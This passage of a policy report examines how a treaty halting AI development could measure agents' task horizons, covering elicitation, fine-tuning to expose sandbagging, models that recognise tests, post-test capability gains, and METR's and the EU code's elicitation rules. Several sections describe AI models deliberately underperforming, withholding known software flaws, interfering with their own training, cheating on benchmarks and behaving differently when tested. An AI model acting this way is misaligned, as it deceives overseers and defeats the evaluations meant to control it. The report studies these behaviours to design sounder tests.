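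The first weak point is the quality and supply of demonstrations. Poor examples from Llama 7B recovered only part of the hidden ability, and perhaps nobody could write good ones for a model that surpasses its testers. Redwood Research notes that people can partly make up for this by spending a week on an example of a task that a model does in minutes. That advantage shrinks for long tasks, because ten demonstrations of 40-hour tasks would take 400 hours of expert work. Few ready-made examples exist, since METR has timed people on only five tasks of eight hours or more.

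Human examples may also teach the wrong approach. In one set of research tasks that Redwood Research cites, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did. An agent trained to work like a person might do worse than one using its own methods. Taylor and colleagues raise a similar concern that training reasoning models on another model's work could harm their distinctive style of thinking.

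Weaker examples are sometimes enough to recover hidden performance. Finke and colleagues report that Ryd and colleagues (2026) recovered almost all the hidden performance of some locked models by fine-tuning them on a weaker model's work, then using reinforcement learning with that weaker model as the judge.

Training also has to work with the number of examples available. Redwood Research argues that "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that a model should learn from few examples, much as a few examples can stop a model refusing. Most of the experiments support this, but they used small models and short tasks. If a model held back on only a few tasks, its training errors would barely increase and training might leave the behaviour in place. In a horizon test, those could be the long tasks that determine whether the agent has crossed the threshold.

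Redwood Research describes a further problem with measuring long horizons. A model might be able to learn from experience over a month of work because skills from shorter tasks carry over. If developers cannot effectively train models on month-long tasks, testers may also be unable to train the model to show that skill.

The last premise is that the model does not interfere with its own training. In reinforcement learning, it could avoid its best approaches so that training never rewards them. Redwood Research suggests that people propose approaches for the model to try, and write examples themselves if it performs suspiciously badly. Interfering with supervised fine-tuning seems much harder, and Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures such as poor examples. A model might still perform well whenever it recognises training and hold back elsewhere.

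Too little training can also give false reassurance. Finke and colleagues built a model that withheld difficult software flaws it knew of. After 64 steps of training on unrelated conversations, it still withheld nearly all of them, but after 512 steps it reported them at a normal rate. By 768 steps, the training had damaged the model and its output was incoherent. A tester should therefore measure at several points during training, not only at the end.

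Based on these experiments, fine-tuning is the best available check on hidden ability, but a model that scores low after fine-tuning could still be capable of more. Goemans and colleagues suggest conservative thresholds to protect against abilities that testers could not elicit, and a halt agreement would need a safety margin for the same reason.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that underperforms only during tests must be able to tell when it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, collects evidence that released models can sometimes do so. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned unprompted about being in an alignment test, and the later Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of adapting its behaviour to tests. During reinforcement learning that aimed only to improve its capabilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed.

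None of this shows that the models were sandbagging. A model that recognises a test may instead try harder or behave better. In peralice's experiment, telling Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark sharply reduced its cheating, which could lengthen its measured horizon where testers count cheating as failure. *EvalDetectBench* warns that knowledge of a test could also help a model cheat. If testers find that a model recognised a test, they therefore know that the result may not reflect normal use, but they don't know whether it is too high or too low.

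Jang and colleagues looked for something closer to sandbagging. They found that leading models could reason explicitly about holding back during training if they had enough information about that training. The models did this more often when they discovered the information in their surroundings than when their instructions supplied it, but they showed little tendency to act on the reasoning. That is reassuring about the models tested, but the tendency can change from one model to the next, and under a treaty, information about the penalty for a high score would be public.

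### What access a treaty tester would need

A tester who can only send prompts to a model can address ordinary under-elicitation but has little protection against sandbagging. The auditing games suggest that a treaty should also give testers the right to fine-tune the exact checkpoint under review and run the result in the full scaffold. A fine-tuning service run by the developer might be enough if it accepted long agent transcripts and did not limit the number of training steps. Methods that work on attention heads and other internals need deeper access, which raises the separate problem of keeping the weights secure.

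The tester would also need time. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 per model, and left one untrained. METR's ordinary measurement takes at least one to two weeks. A treaty test would need one measurement before training and others afterwards, with different numbers of examples and with repeated trials, because results vary so much from one trial to the next. Three further measurements of a thousand runs each would cost about $30,000 at AISI's average price. With time to prepare demonstrations and investigate odd results, a month looks like a minimum, and two months would be safer.

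Even then, the testers might not match the people they stand in for. Redwood Research argues that a test of what people could get from a model depends on the testers having at least as much skill and labour as those people. Under a halt agreement, those people include the developer's own engineers, who know the model better than the inspectors do and can keep working on it after the inspection ends.

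A longer test also leaves more time for the frontier horizon to grow. At the current rate of progress, it grows by about 21% in one month and 47% in two. A treaty that allowed two months for testing would have to pause the developer's work during the test or set the threshold low enough to allow for that growth.

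## Gains after the test: Claude Mythos Preview and later improvements

A measured horizon applies to one version of a model on one date. In the spring of 2026, AISI published results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about a month apart, and the newer one completed a simulated network that the older one had failed to complete.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers an earlier checkpoint of the model, which completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It never completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), published on 15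 May, reports that AISI announced results for a newer checkpoint on 13 May. The newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, and was the first model to complete both.

With only ten attempts, a newer checkpoint that was no better than the older one would still come out at least this far ahead on The Last Ones about 18% of the time. The newer checkpoint's odds of success there were 3.5 times the older one's. If the same improvement held at every task length, the horizon of an agent with b = 1 would be 3.5 times as long, but the 95% confidence interval for that factor runs from about 0.5 to 22. The Cooling Tower result also favors the newer checkpoint, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is very uncertain.

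Both checkpoints had up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The earlier one was still making progress at that limit, but McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer one's average progress had levelled off. A larger budget might therefore have closed part of the gap.

AISI did not say what Anthropic had changed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the weaker version as an early internal checkpoint. It calls the stronger one the "April" version, which Anthropic released to participants in its cybersecurity initiative, Project Glasswing. The stronger version may therefore have existed when AISI published its first results. Some outside comparisons also used the early version and found it close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, so people who disagreed about Mythos Preview's abilities had sometimes tested different versions of it.

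The version under test can change during the test. METR received one checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR that the second was final. The next day, it warned that a bug might have affected the results and said METR should ideally rerun the tests. A treaty could tie each result to a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, so that any new checkpoint would need its own result. But the same weights can achieve more with better scaffolds, new prompts or cheaper tokens.

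### Gains without retraining

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, including tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several solutions, and better fine-tuning data. Researchers had tested these techniques on different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

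The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is C′/C. C is the compute used to train a model whose performance is measured with the technique added. C′ is the estimated compute a developer would need to train a model that performs equally well without the technique.

In one example, a model was trained to check solutions to mathematics problems. Training it on human judgments of every step, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, raised the success rate by 8 percentage points. Using a model with 200 times as much pretraining compute raised it by 20 points. If performance rises with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much pretraining compute.

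Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many exceeded 20. Fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, needed no training and had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. That figure is probably too high, because the larger model in the comparison had too little training for its size, and other data gave much lower estimates. Still, the result shows that a new way of prompting can improve a finished model, a possibility raised in at least one draft treaty on halting AI development.

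The compute-equivalent gain does not convert into hours of task horizon. A high value may mean only that extra training compute barely improves performance on a particular benchmark. The measure also works poorly for agents, because a bare language model cannot attempt tasks that require it to run code.

METR (2024) measured agents directly, on 195 moderately easy tasks. In a simple scaffold, the raw pretrained version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time. This gain from OpenAI's further training was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to the estimates Davidson and colleagues used.

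METR then gave the June version the scaffold improvements it had made over about a year. These included more tools, better prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. If the odds of success improved equally at every task length, OpenAI's training would have made the horizon of an agent with b = 1 about eight times as long, and METR's scaffold work would have lengthened it by 43%.

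Neither number is a firm guide to later models. METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably exaggerates the gain from training. The scaffold figure may be too low, since METR wrote in *Resources* that significantly better results were likely with access to the weights or a more flexible fine-tuning service. The difference between the two numbers matters for a treaty because the large gain came from training, which changes the weights and so would change their fingerprint, while a better scaffold does not change the weights.

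Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, so asking a recent model to think step by step probably adds little. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates the compute-equivalent gain of these reasoning models at about ten on three science and mathematics benchmarks. Other small changes to a prompt can still matter. Under the assumptions used earlier, the one line that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating in peralice's experiment would lengthen a horizon by a factor of up to 2.7.

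### Cheaper tokens and MirrorCode

A budget that looks extravagant at the time of a test may be ordinary a year later. Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate is that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used set of benchmarks falls by a factor of about 73 a year. A weighted average gives about 32,000, but only 27 without one outlying score level, so the rate is very uncertain. These figures track the cheapest model that reaches the score, so much of the fall comes from newer models. They do not measure how fast the tested model itself gets cheaper to run.

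If the price of running the tested model halves, the same money buys twice as many tokens. Under AISI's power law, an agent that had been running out of tokens could then finish tasks 2 to 2.7 times as long. AISI found that horizons rose sevenfold between its small and large budgets, which gives an idea of how much more an agent could do for the same money after a price cut.

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, shows what very large budgets can achieve. The agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original, read the documentation and use sample tests. According to Epoch AI, the new program must match the original's output exactly on every test, and on average 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent.

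Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, the same job would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, so even they count as failures under the benchmark's rule.

*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) treats such results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. Two to 17 working weeks is 80 to 680 hours, while METR had measured a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for the previous version, Opus 4.6. The comparison overstates what the larger budget added, because MirrorCode gives agents an exact specification and constant feedback, which suit them, and they may have seen some of the programs during training. Epoch AI found that agents succeeded on programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on some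 that did, but it could not rule out that memorisation affected the results.

Token budgets have already grown. The original MirrorCode study allowed a billion tokens per run for most tasks and set no time limit. AISI notes that one recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. Epoch AI's public leaderboard now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days, but it also uses a different selection of tasks and programming languages, so comparing its scores with the original study's would not isolate the effect of the budget.

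One run on a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would have stopped it just over a third of the way through. At that price, running each of 50 such tasks six times would cost $780,000, more than twice the earlier estimate for billion-token runs.

### METR's six-month projection

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max offers a template for tests that also cover future models. METR measured a horizon of two hours and 42 minutes. It also asked whether any model OpenAI might develop in the next six months could speed up AI research more than tenfold, or acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people.

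METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible values for the model's horizon and for the growth rate of OpenAI's horizons, then projected each combination forward. It moved the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been using a similar model internally before release. For each future date, METR took the value that 97.5% of the projections fell below. This gave a worst case of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR believed that most other projections from the trend would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and that agents at that level would still be too unreliable to pose either risk.

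Three months later, METR measured a horizon of almost 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. This does not refute the projection, which covered only OpenAI. METR had also moved by then to the larger task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Dividing Opus 4.6's horizon by 1.55 to adjust for this would give just under eight hours, still nearly three times the figure for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A treaty that covered several companies therefore could not safely base its margin on one company's trend.

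METR also found that its earlier reasoning was circular. It had defined further incremental development as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, which assumes a limit on the capability gain that the assessment is supposed to predict. METR now prefers to define further development by inputs such as calendar time and computing power. This definition would also suit a treaty, because an inspector can check a developer's compute use before anyone tests the new model.

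The projection assumed no exceptional breakthrough and no unusually large increase in compute. OpenAI gave METR confidential information about these assumptions, which METR did not verify. Inspectors under a halt agreement would need the developer's training plans and compute records to check such assumptions.

### How large a safety margin

METR's projection includes OpenAI's future models as well as improvements to the one METR tested. The 3.6-month doubling time is also calculated across successive leading models, so it includes the effects of new pretraining and new designs. It does not measure how fast a single model improves after its test.

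For both kinds of growth, if horizons grow by a factor G before the next test can stop development, the trigger must equal the limit divided by G. If later improvements double horizons in that time, the trigger for a 40-hour limit must be a measured horizon of 20 hours. If horizons double every d months, G over m months is 2^(m/d).

The table applies this to a 40-hour limit. The evidence doesn't support a reliable growth rate for a single model, so the middle column assumes one doubling a year. That is faster than the 43% gain from METR's year of scaffold work but slower than the central estimate of 3.5 for the newer Mythos checkpoint.

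| Time until the next result | Trigger if one model's horizon doubles each year | Trigger if new models double horizons every 3.6 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 33.6 hours | 22.4 hours |
| 6 months | 28.3 hours | 12.6 hours |
| 12 months | 20 hours | 4 hours |

The middle column applies if developers must submit every new model for testing before anyone uses it, and the right-hand column applies if they can train and use new models between scheduled tests. The gap runs from when the developer saves the tested checkpoint until the next result is ready. If tests are held every six months and each takes two months, the gap can reach eight months, and the right-hand trigger drops to 8.6 hours.

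At the current rate of progress, each doubling of the margin brings the halt forward by 3.6 months, so developers would have a strong reason to argue for a small margin. But a larger margin lowers the trigger, which makes it easier to measure whether a model has reached it. METR's January 2026 suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so a 40-hour limit would need a margin of at least 2.5 for that suite to be usable at the trigger.

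A treaty could also build in a margin by lowering the success rate at which it measures the horizon. Davidson and colleagues describe a policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded 10% of the time and reached a capability threshold if it passed half the tasks. On METR's curve with b = 1, the tasks that an agent completes 10% of the time are nine times as long as its 50% horizon. With b = 0.8, they are almost 16 times as long. An agent would therefore reach a 40-hour limit at 10% success when its 50% horizon was 4.4 hours if b = 1, or 2.6 hours if b = 0.8. A fixed factor is more predictable because it gives every model the same margin.

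### Scheduled tests and tests after changes

Retesting on a fixed schedule catches gains from every source, including outsiders' scaffolds and falling prices, without relying on the developer to report anything. But a developer can delay measurement of its strongest checkpoint by finishing it just after a test. AISI published its two sets of results for Mythos Preview about five weeks apart, so under a quarterly schedule the stronger checkpoint would have gone unmeasured for about two more months.

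Retesting after defined changes can close that gap, but the amount of further training is a poor trigger. A treaty might, for example, require a new test whenever further training used more than 1% of the original compute. Among the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, this rule would have applied to the training on scientific papers that produced the mathematics model Minerva, which used about 10%. It would not have applied to the training that taught GPT-3 to follow instructions, which used only about 0.3% but had a compute-equivalent gain above 130 on some benchmarks, though none on many others.

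Counting any change to the weights would be safer. Developers save checkpoints too often to test each one fully, so the rule could cover only those that staff or customers use, and testing could begin with a short screen. The 186 runs on METR's tasks of eight hours or more could serve as this screen. An agent with b = 1 that had passed half of these runs would pass about two-thirds if its horizon doubled. The standard error of the difference is at most about 5 percentage points, so the screen would usually detect a doubling.

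A 20% longer horizon would raise the pass rate by less than 5 points, which the screen could easily miss. That is acceptable, because METR sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. If a rule required a full test after every such difference, noise would trigger most of the tests.

A margin of two looks defensible if every new set of weights in use gets at least this screening and the full test is repeated every six months. The margin then has to cover only better scaffolds, new prompts and larger budgets. METR's year of scaffold work added less than a factor of two. If developers can keep training and using new models between tests, a margin of two lasts only 3.6 months.

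Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers could use a smaller margin if they monitored how customers used their models and blocked risky enhancements. This works only while the developer controls access. Once a model's weights are public or stolen, a retest can show that the model has crossed the threshold, but nobody can recall it. A model released with public weights would therefore need a margin large enough for every later improvement.

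## Elicitation rules already written: METR's guidelines and the EU code of practice

Two documents already contain rules meant to prevent under-elicitation. METR's 2024 guidelines give testers step-by-step instructions for dealing with an agent's failures. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, places broader duties on the AI companies that sign it. Both leave much to the tester's judgement, and a party to a halt agreement could use that freedom to keep its measured horizon low.

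### METR's procedure

METR wrote the guidelines to accompany an example protocol for testing risks from autonomous AI systems, though it thought they could help with any test of a model's capabilities (METR, 2024). The aim is a score that reflects what the model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the tester having to do all of that work first. Thieves could do some of that work by fine-tuning a stolen model, and the users of a popular model will do some by trying many prompts. METR also considered that a developer might cheat by adjusting a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the abilities those tasks require.

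The tester begins with basic elicitation, including at least some fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and pursues a goal. The scaffold must let the model reason step by step, run commands and see the results, and it must handle tasks too long for the model's context. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the tester either runs several and uses the best performer, or justifies choosing one as the best. A new model that seems worse than its predecessors at basic skills, such as using its tools properly, needs more work before the test.

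The tester then runs the agent on development tasks, which are separate from the test tasks, and sorts its failures into three kinds:

- A spurious failure has little to do with ability, and a small fix would work on almost any task. For example, the agent submits its answer without checking it, though it has plenty of tokens left. The tester must fix all of these, including those that first appear on the test tasks.
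- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The tester makes a good-faith best effort to fix these on the development tasks and lets any that remain on the test tasks stand.
- A trade-off has an easy fix for one kind of task that may cause trouble on others. An agent might check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. The tester can either treat such failures as spurious or work on them during development and accept the rest.

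The tester can stop working on the development tasks after fixing every spurious failure and addressing all the other major types of failure. The tester can also stop after addressing the five most important causes of failure if new types keep emerging.

On the test tasks, METR allows three remedies for a spurious failure. The tester can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the fault and let the agent continue from there, or count the run as a success. These remedies can give very different task horizons. Suppose that 30% of failures are spurious at every task length for the hypothetical agent with an eight-hour horizon and b = 1. If the tester reruns them and the reruns succeed as often as the agent's other runs, the horizon rises to 11.4 hours. If the tester counts them as successes, the agent passes half its runs on 20-hour tasks.

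If half of all failures are spurious, rerunning those failures gives a horizon of 16 hours, but counting them as successes gives no horizon, because the agent's success rate never falls below 50%. A share that high is possible, since Kwa and colleagues attributed half of the failed o1 runs they read to the agent giving up too early, which METR's guidelines often treat as spurious. A treaty that borrowed this procedure should therefore require reruns or patches.

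### Checks on the tester, and the method's record

METR proposes that a third party read the transcripts of the test runs. Every failed run needs a summary of what went wrong, and the reviewer confirms that the failure was real or a trade-off. The failure must also meet one of several other conditions. For example, the tester tried and failed to fix it during development, or it never appeared on the development tasks.

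The guidelines also list warning signs. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. Very uneven results on one task, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, may also suggest it. If the total score is significantly lower after the tester has excluded or repeated runs, METR treats that as evidence of gaming.

METR's guidelines make it harder to discard a success than to fix the cause of a failure. A tester who suspects a task was too easy can change and rerun it only if the code has a clear bug or a new human trial shows that the task takes less time than first recorded. An unusually high score is not enough to prove that a model memorised the answer. Under a halt agreement, these limits would stop a developer from explaining away results that threatened its work.

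Finally, the testers write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. They vouch only that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain, so another team might still find one by trying 100 strategies. METR says that another team should ideally try to beat the result later. It also suggests, but does not require, running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to check whether testers can recover ability they know is there.

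When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation using this method or confirmed that the three kinds of failure behave as described. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month. It also warned that misclassifying failures could make the result too high or too low.

METR has used parts of the method since. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), METR's founder described removing spurious failures on the development tasks before running the test, and METR's horizon measurements still do this. Later in 2024, METR tested o1-preview and could not confidently put an upper limit on its abilities, partly because many failures still looked fixable. A treaty would need a rule for that situation, because otherwise a developer could wait for the testing period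 to run out.

The guidelines are still at version 0.1 and lack a reference model's benchmark score, which METR planned to add after a full trial. METR (2025) later published a template to help companies write safety frameworks under the EU code, with sections on testers' qualifications, resources and rigour.

### What the EU code requires

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose models, whose risks include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. The code requires signatories to test these models with "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". The signatories' techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. The code lists test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as examples but doesn't specify amounts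 for any of them.

At a minimum, signatories' elicitation must match the skills of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario under study, and it must match how signatories expect the model to be used. The expected-use standard alone can allow a weak test. OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for coding, and its own Codex scaffold was a natural choice for the expected use, but METR measured a far shorter horizon with Codex than with another scaffold. Testing only in Codex would have met this standard but missed most of the measured horizon, so the strength of the test depends heavily on what "state-of-the-art" requires beyond these minimums.

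The code's provisions on resources are more specific in places. Testers must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse an evaluation, and the code gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most cases. That is close to METR's estimate of a month, but it would be tight if the tester also had to fine-tune the model several times to check for sandbagging. Compute budgets must be "adequate", including for long runs, parallel runs and reruns. Testers must also have engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the score.

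Testers get access, as appropriate, to the model's reasoning, its internal activity and its gradients, which show how changes to the weights would affect its output. They also get the version with the fewest safety measures. This access would include the refusal-free version and raw reasoning that METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the deeper access that some methods of detecting sandbagging need.

Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders test the model in addition to their own staff. They are exempt if they search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody suitable. They are also exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. One condition for this second exemption is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that add no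 material risk. A poorly elicited model could therefore avoid the outside test that would have exposed the poor elicitation. The company must use state-of-the-art methods for these benchmarks too and have no other reason to think the model riskier, but it makes that assessment itself.

Each signatory reports to the Commission's AI Office on how it elicited and scored the model. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to reveal many faults. If a token limit had cut off 10% of runs, five random runs would have a 41% chance of including a truncated run, and it would take 22 runs to raise that chance to 90%. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

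Several other duties resemble what a halt agreement would need. Companies must apply a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test, though the code does not set its size. They must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and whenever further training, new tools or more compute materially changes what a model can do. They must also outline how they intend to develop the model over the next six months.

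Under the code's stopping rule, a signatory may continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria for that judgement. The full assessment is due before a model goes on sale. Earlier tests can be lighter and need not meet the rules on elicitation. A halt agreement would need the full assessment during development, early enough to stop the work.

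### The code's legal force in late 2026

The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts drafted it, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. If a company signs the code, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows it. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

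Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 for new models and follows a year later for models already on the market when the obligations took effect in August 2025. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it and a secure channel for whistleblowers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with additional questions for the companies behind the most advanced models.

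The European Commission is still working out who counts as a qualified external evaluator. In October 2026 it published *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report on a planned system for scoring evaluators on their expertise and independence. According to the report, the AI Office's views may change. In January 2027 the office will hold another workshop, on evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. The Commission's *Call for participants* lists questions that would also arise under a treaty, such as who settles disputes over the scope of a test and on what grounds a company can redact the findings.

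Legal powers also do not guarantee quick access. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported a three-month delay. At the current rate of progress, frontier models' task horizons grow by about 78% in three months.

Companies have also made their own promises about elicitation, but they can rewrite them. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to testing models without safety training and considering what a realistic attacker could add through scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework describes tests that approximate everything an adversary could get from the model, using its highest settings, the best available scaffolds and a version that rarely refuses. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is looser, because the company only seeks to equip models with "appropriate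 scaffolding" and other enhancements.

Companies' reports can be more specific than their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published tests of eight companies with the code's rules on elicitation. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and best-of-five results in some tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

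The table compares the two sets of rules.

| | METR's guidelines | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in numbers | The five main causes of failure | 20 business days for testing, as an example; five random samples per evaluation; updated reports every six months |
| Left to judgement | Which failures are spurious; how much effort to spend on real ones; token budget; number of attempts | What is state of the art; which misusers to match; how much compute is adequate; the size of the safety margin |
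| Who checks | A third party who reads the transcripts | Outside evaluators whom the company appoints; the AI Office |

Neither document specifies how many attempts an agent gets. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an independent checklist, recommends allowing many attempts when they are relevant to the threat, as in coding. The earlier calculations show that going from one attempt to five could double a task horizon or lengthen it much more.

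### How a narrow reading could shorten a horizon

A developer that wants a high score will take "state of the art" and "best effort" to require thorough elicitation, but one that must stop work if the score is too high has an incentive to take them to require little. The wording of both documents allows this.

In METR's procedure, the result can depend on how the tester labels failures. If the tester in the earlier example labeled the spurious failures as real, the horizon would stay at eight hours instead of rising to 11.4. With a ten-hour threshold, that choice would determine whether development stopped. METR treats giving up on a task with plenty of tokens left as a spurious failure, but giving up too easily on a particular approach as a trade-off, and many transcripts could support either label.

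A tester could also exploit METR's guidelines by picking a few easy development tasks on which the agent rarely fails, because the reviewer accepts a real failure or a trade-off that never appeared during development. The tester could abuse the five-cause rule too, by splitting one broad problem with the scaffold into five narrow causes, fixing those and stopping when others appear.

The declaration covers only what the testers know. A company could keep its testing team away from the engineers who build its best internal tools, and the testers could then truthfully declare that they knew of no easy improvement. The word "dramatically" is also vague enough to give them leeway, as "drastically" was in OpenAI's assurance to METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's proposal that a second team try to beat the score would be a better safeguard, because it tests the claim without requiring proof of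 what the first team knew.

Under the EU code, "state of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond "best practice", which means the methods that providers of advanced models accept as the best. If every provider gained from low scores, they could all accept weak methods. Including research in the definition helps, but research can also support a weak test. AISI published cyber horizons measured with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, so a company could have defended that limit by citing a leading government institute. That defence would be much weaker now that AISI has published its comparison with a larger budget.

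The duty to match likely misusers has a similar problem, because the company writes the risk scenario. A scenario about one amateur with a small budget calls for much less elicitation than one about a well-funded group. If the danger is that the company's own staff will use the agent to speed up AI research, the elicitation must match what its best engineers could do.

Martino Lena (2026) makes a broader version of this criticism in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they do not have to disclose these as decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The code already partly does this, because signatories must keep track of key decisions, justify their methods and give this information to the AI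 Office on request. The public would not necessarily see it, and under a treaty the other parties might not either.

A regulator can limit narrow readings of a rule by interpreting it in light of its purpose. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the code's provisions on who within a company is responsible for risk by considering their ordinary meaning, the surrounding law and their purpose. Read the same way, the elicitation duty would rule out a token budget that a company had chosen to keep the score down, even if other testers had used the same budget.

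International law likewise requires states to interpret treaties in good faith and in light of their purpose. But the EU has a regulator that can demand documents, run its own tests and fine companies. A halt agreement would have no such regulator unless the parties created one, and a government wanting to protect its own developers could defend a narrow reading of the treaty for months.

### Fixed numbers and how quickly they age

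The EU's drafters tightened the code's reporting duties instead of adopting the obvious remedy, which is to replace judgement with numbers. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators and said that stakeholders should not expect any in the final version.

They had good reason to be wary, because numbers in this field go out of date within months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. Under AISI's power law, tasks ten times as long need five to ten times as many tokens. A token budget just large enough for frontier models when the parties signed would therefore be far too small a year later. References to specific models go out of date as quickly. METR's guidelines suggest GPT-4 as a reference model, and some of the models METR once tested are no longer available. A party that benefited from an outdated number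 could insist on the agreed text, and amending a treaty can take years.

This objection is weaker for a halt agreement than for a general safety rule, because the threshold fixes the length of the tasks that matter. For a 40-hour limit, the earlier estimate was 66 to 200 million tokens per run. That number does not rise just because frontier models improve, and it may fall as models learn to solve the same tasks with fewer tokens. It could still be too low, because it comes from the cheapest successful runs.

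A numeric minimum and a best-effort rule work better together than either does alone. An outdated minimum does harm when meeting it is enough to comply, but it does little if the tester must still do more whenever more would help. The minimum also makes some breaches easy to prove, because the logs show whether a run had 66 million tokens. Proving a lack of best effort is harder, because it means showing what the tester could have done instead.

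The number of runs per task, the share of failed runs that an outsider reads and the days allowed for testing need not change with every new model. A stopping rule also need not change. If testers must keep doubling the token budget until the last doubling adds less than an agreed number of percentage points to the success rate, the budget grows with the model's ability to use it. METR's rule about the five main causes of failure works in a similar way, but a tester can define the causes differently. Token counts and success rates are harder to dispute, provided that someone other than the developer records them.

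## Treaty drafts: who would run the tests and how results could be checked

No published treaty draft appears to use a task horizon as its trigger or to set rules for elicitation. The most detailed drafts instead limit the computing power used for training, which inspectors can check by counting chips and monitoring data centres. These drafts provide for capability tests but leave the methods to a technical body that the parties would set up.

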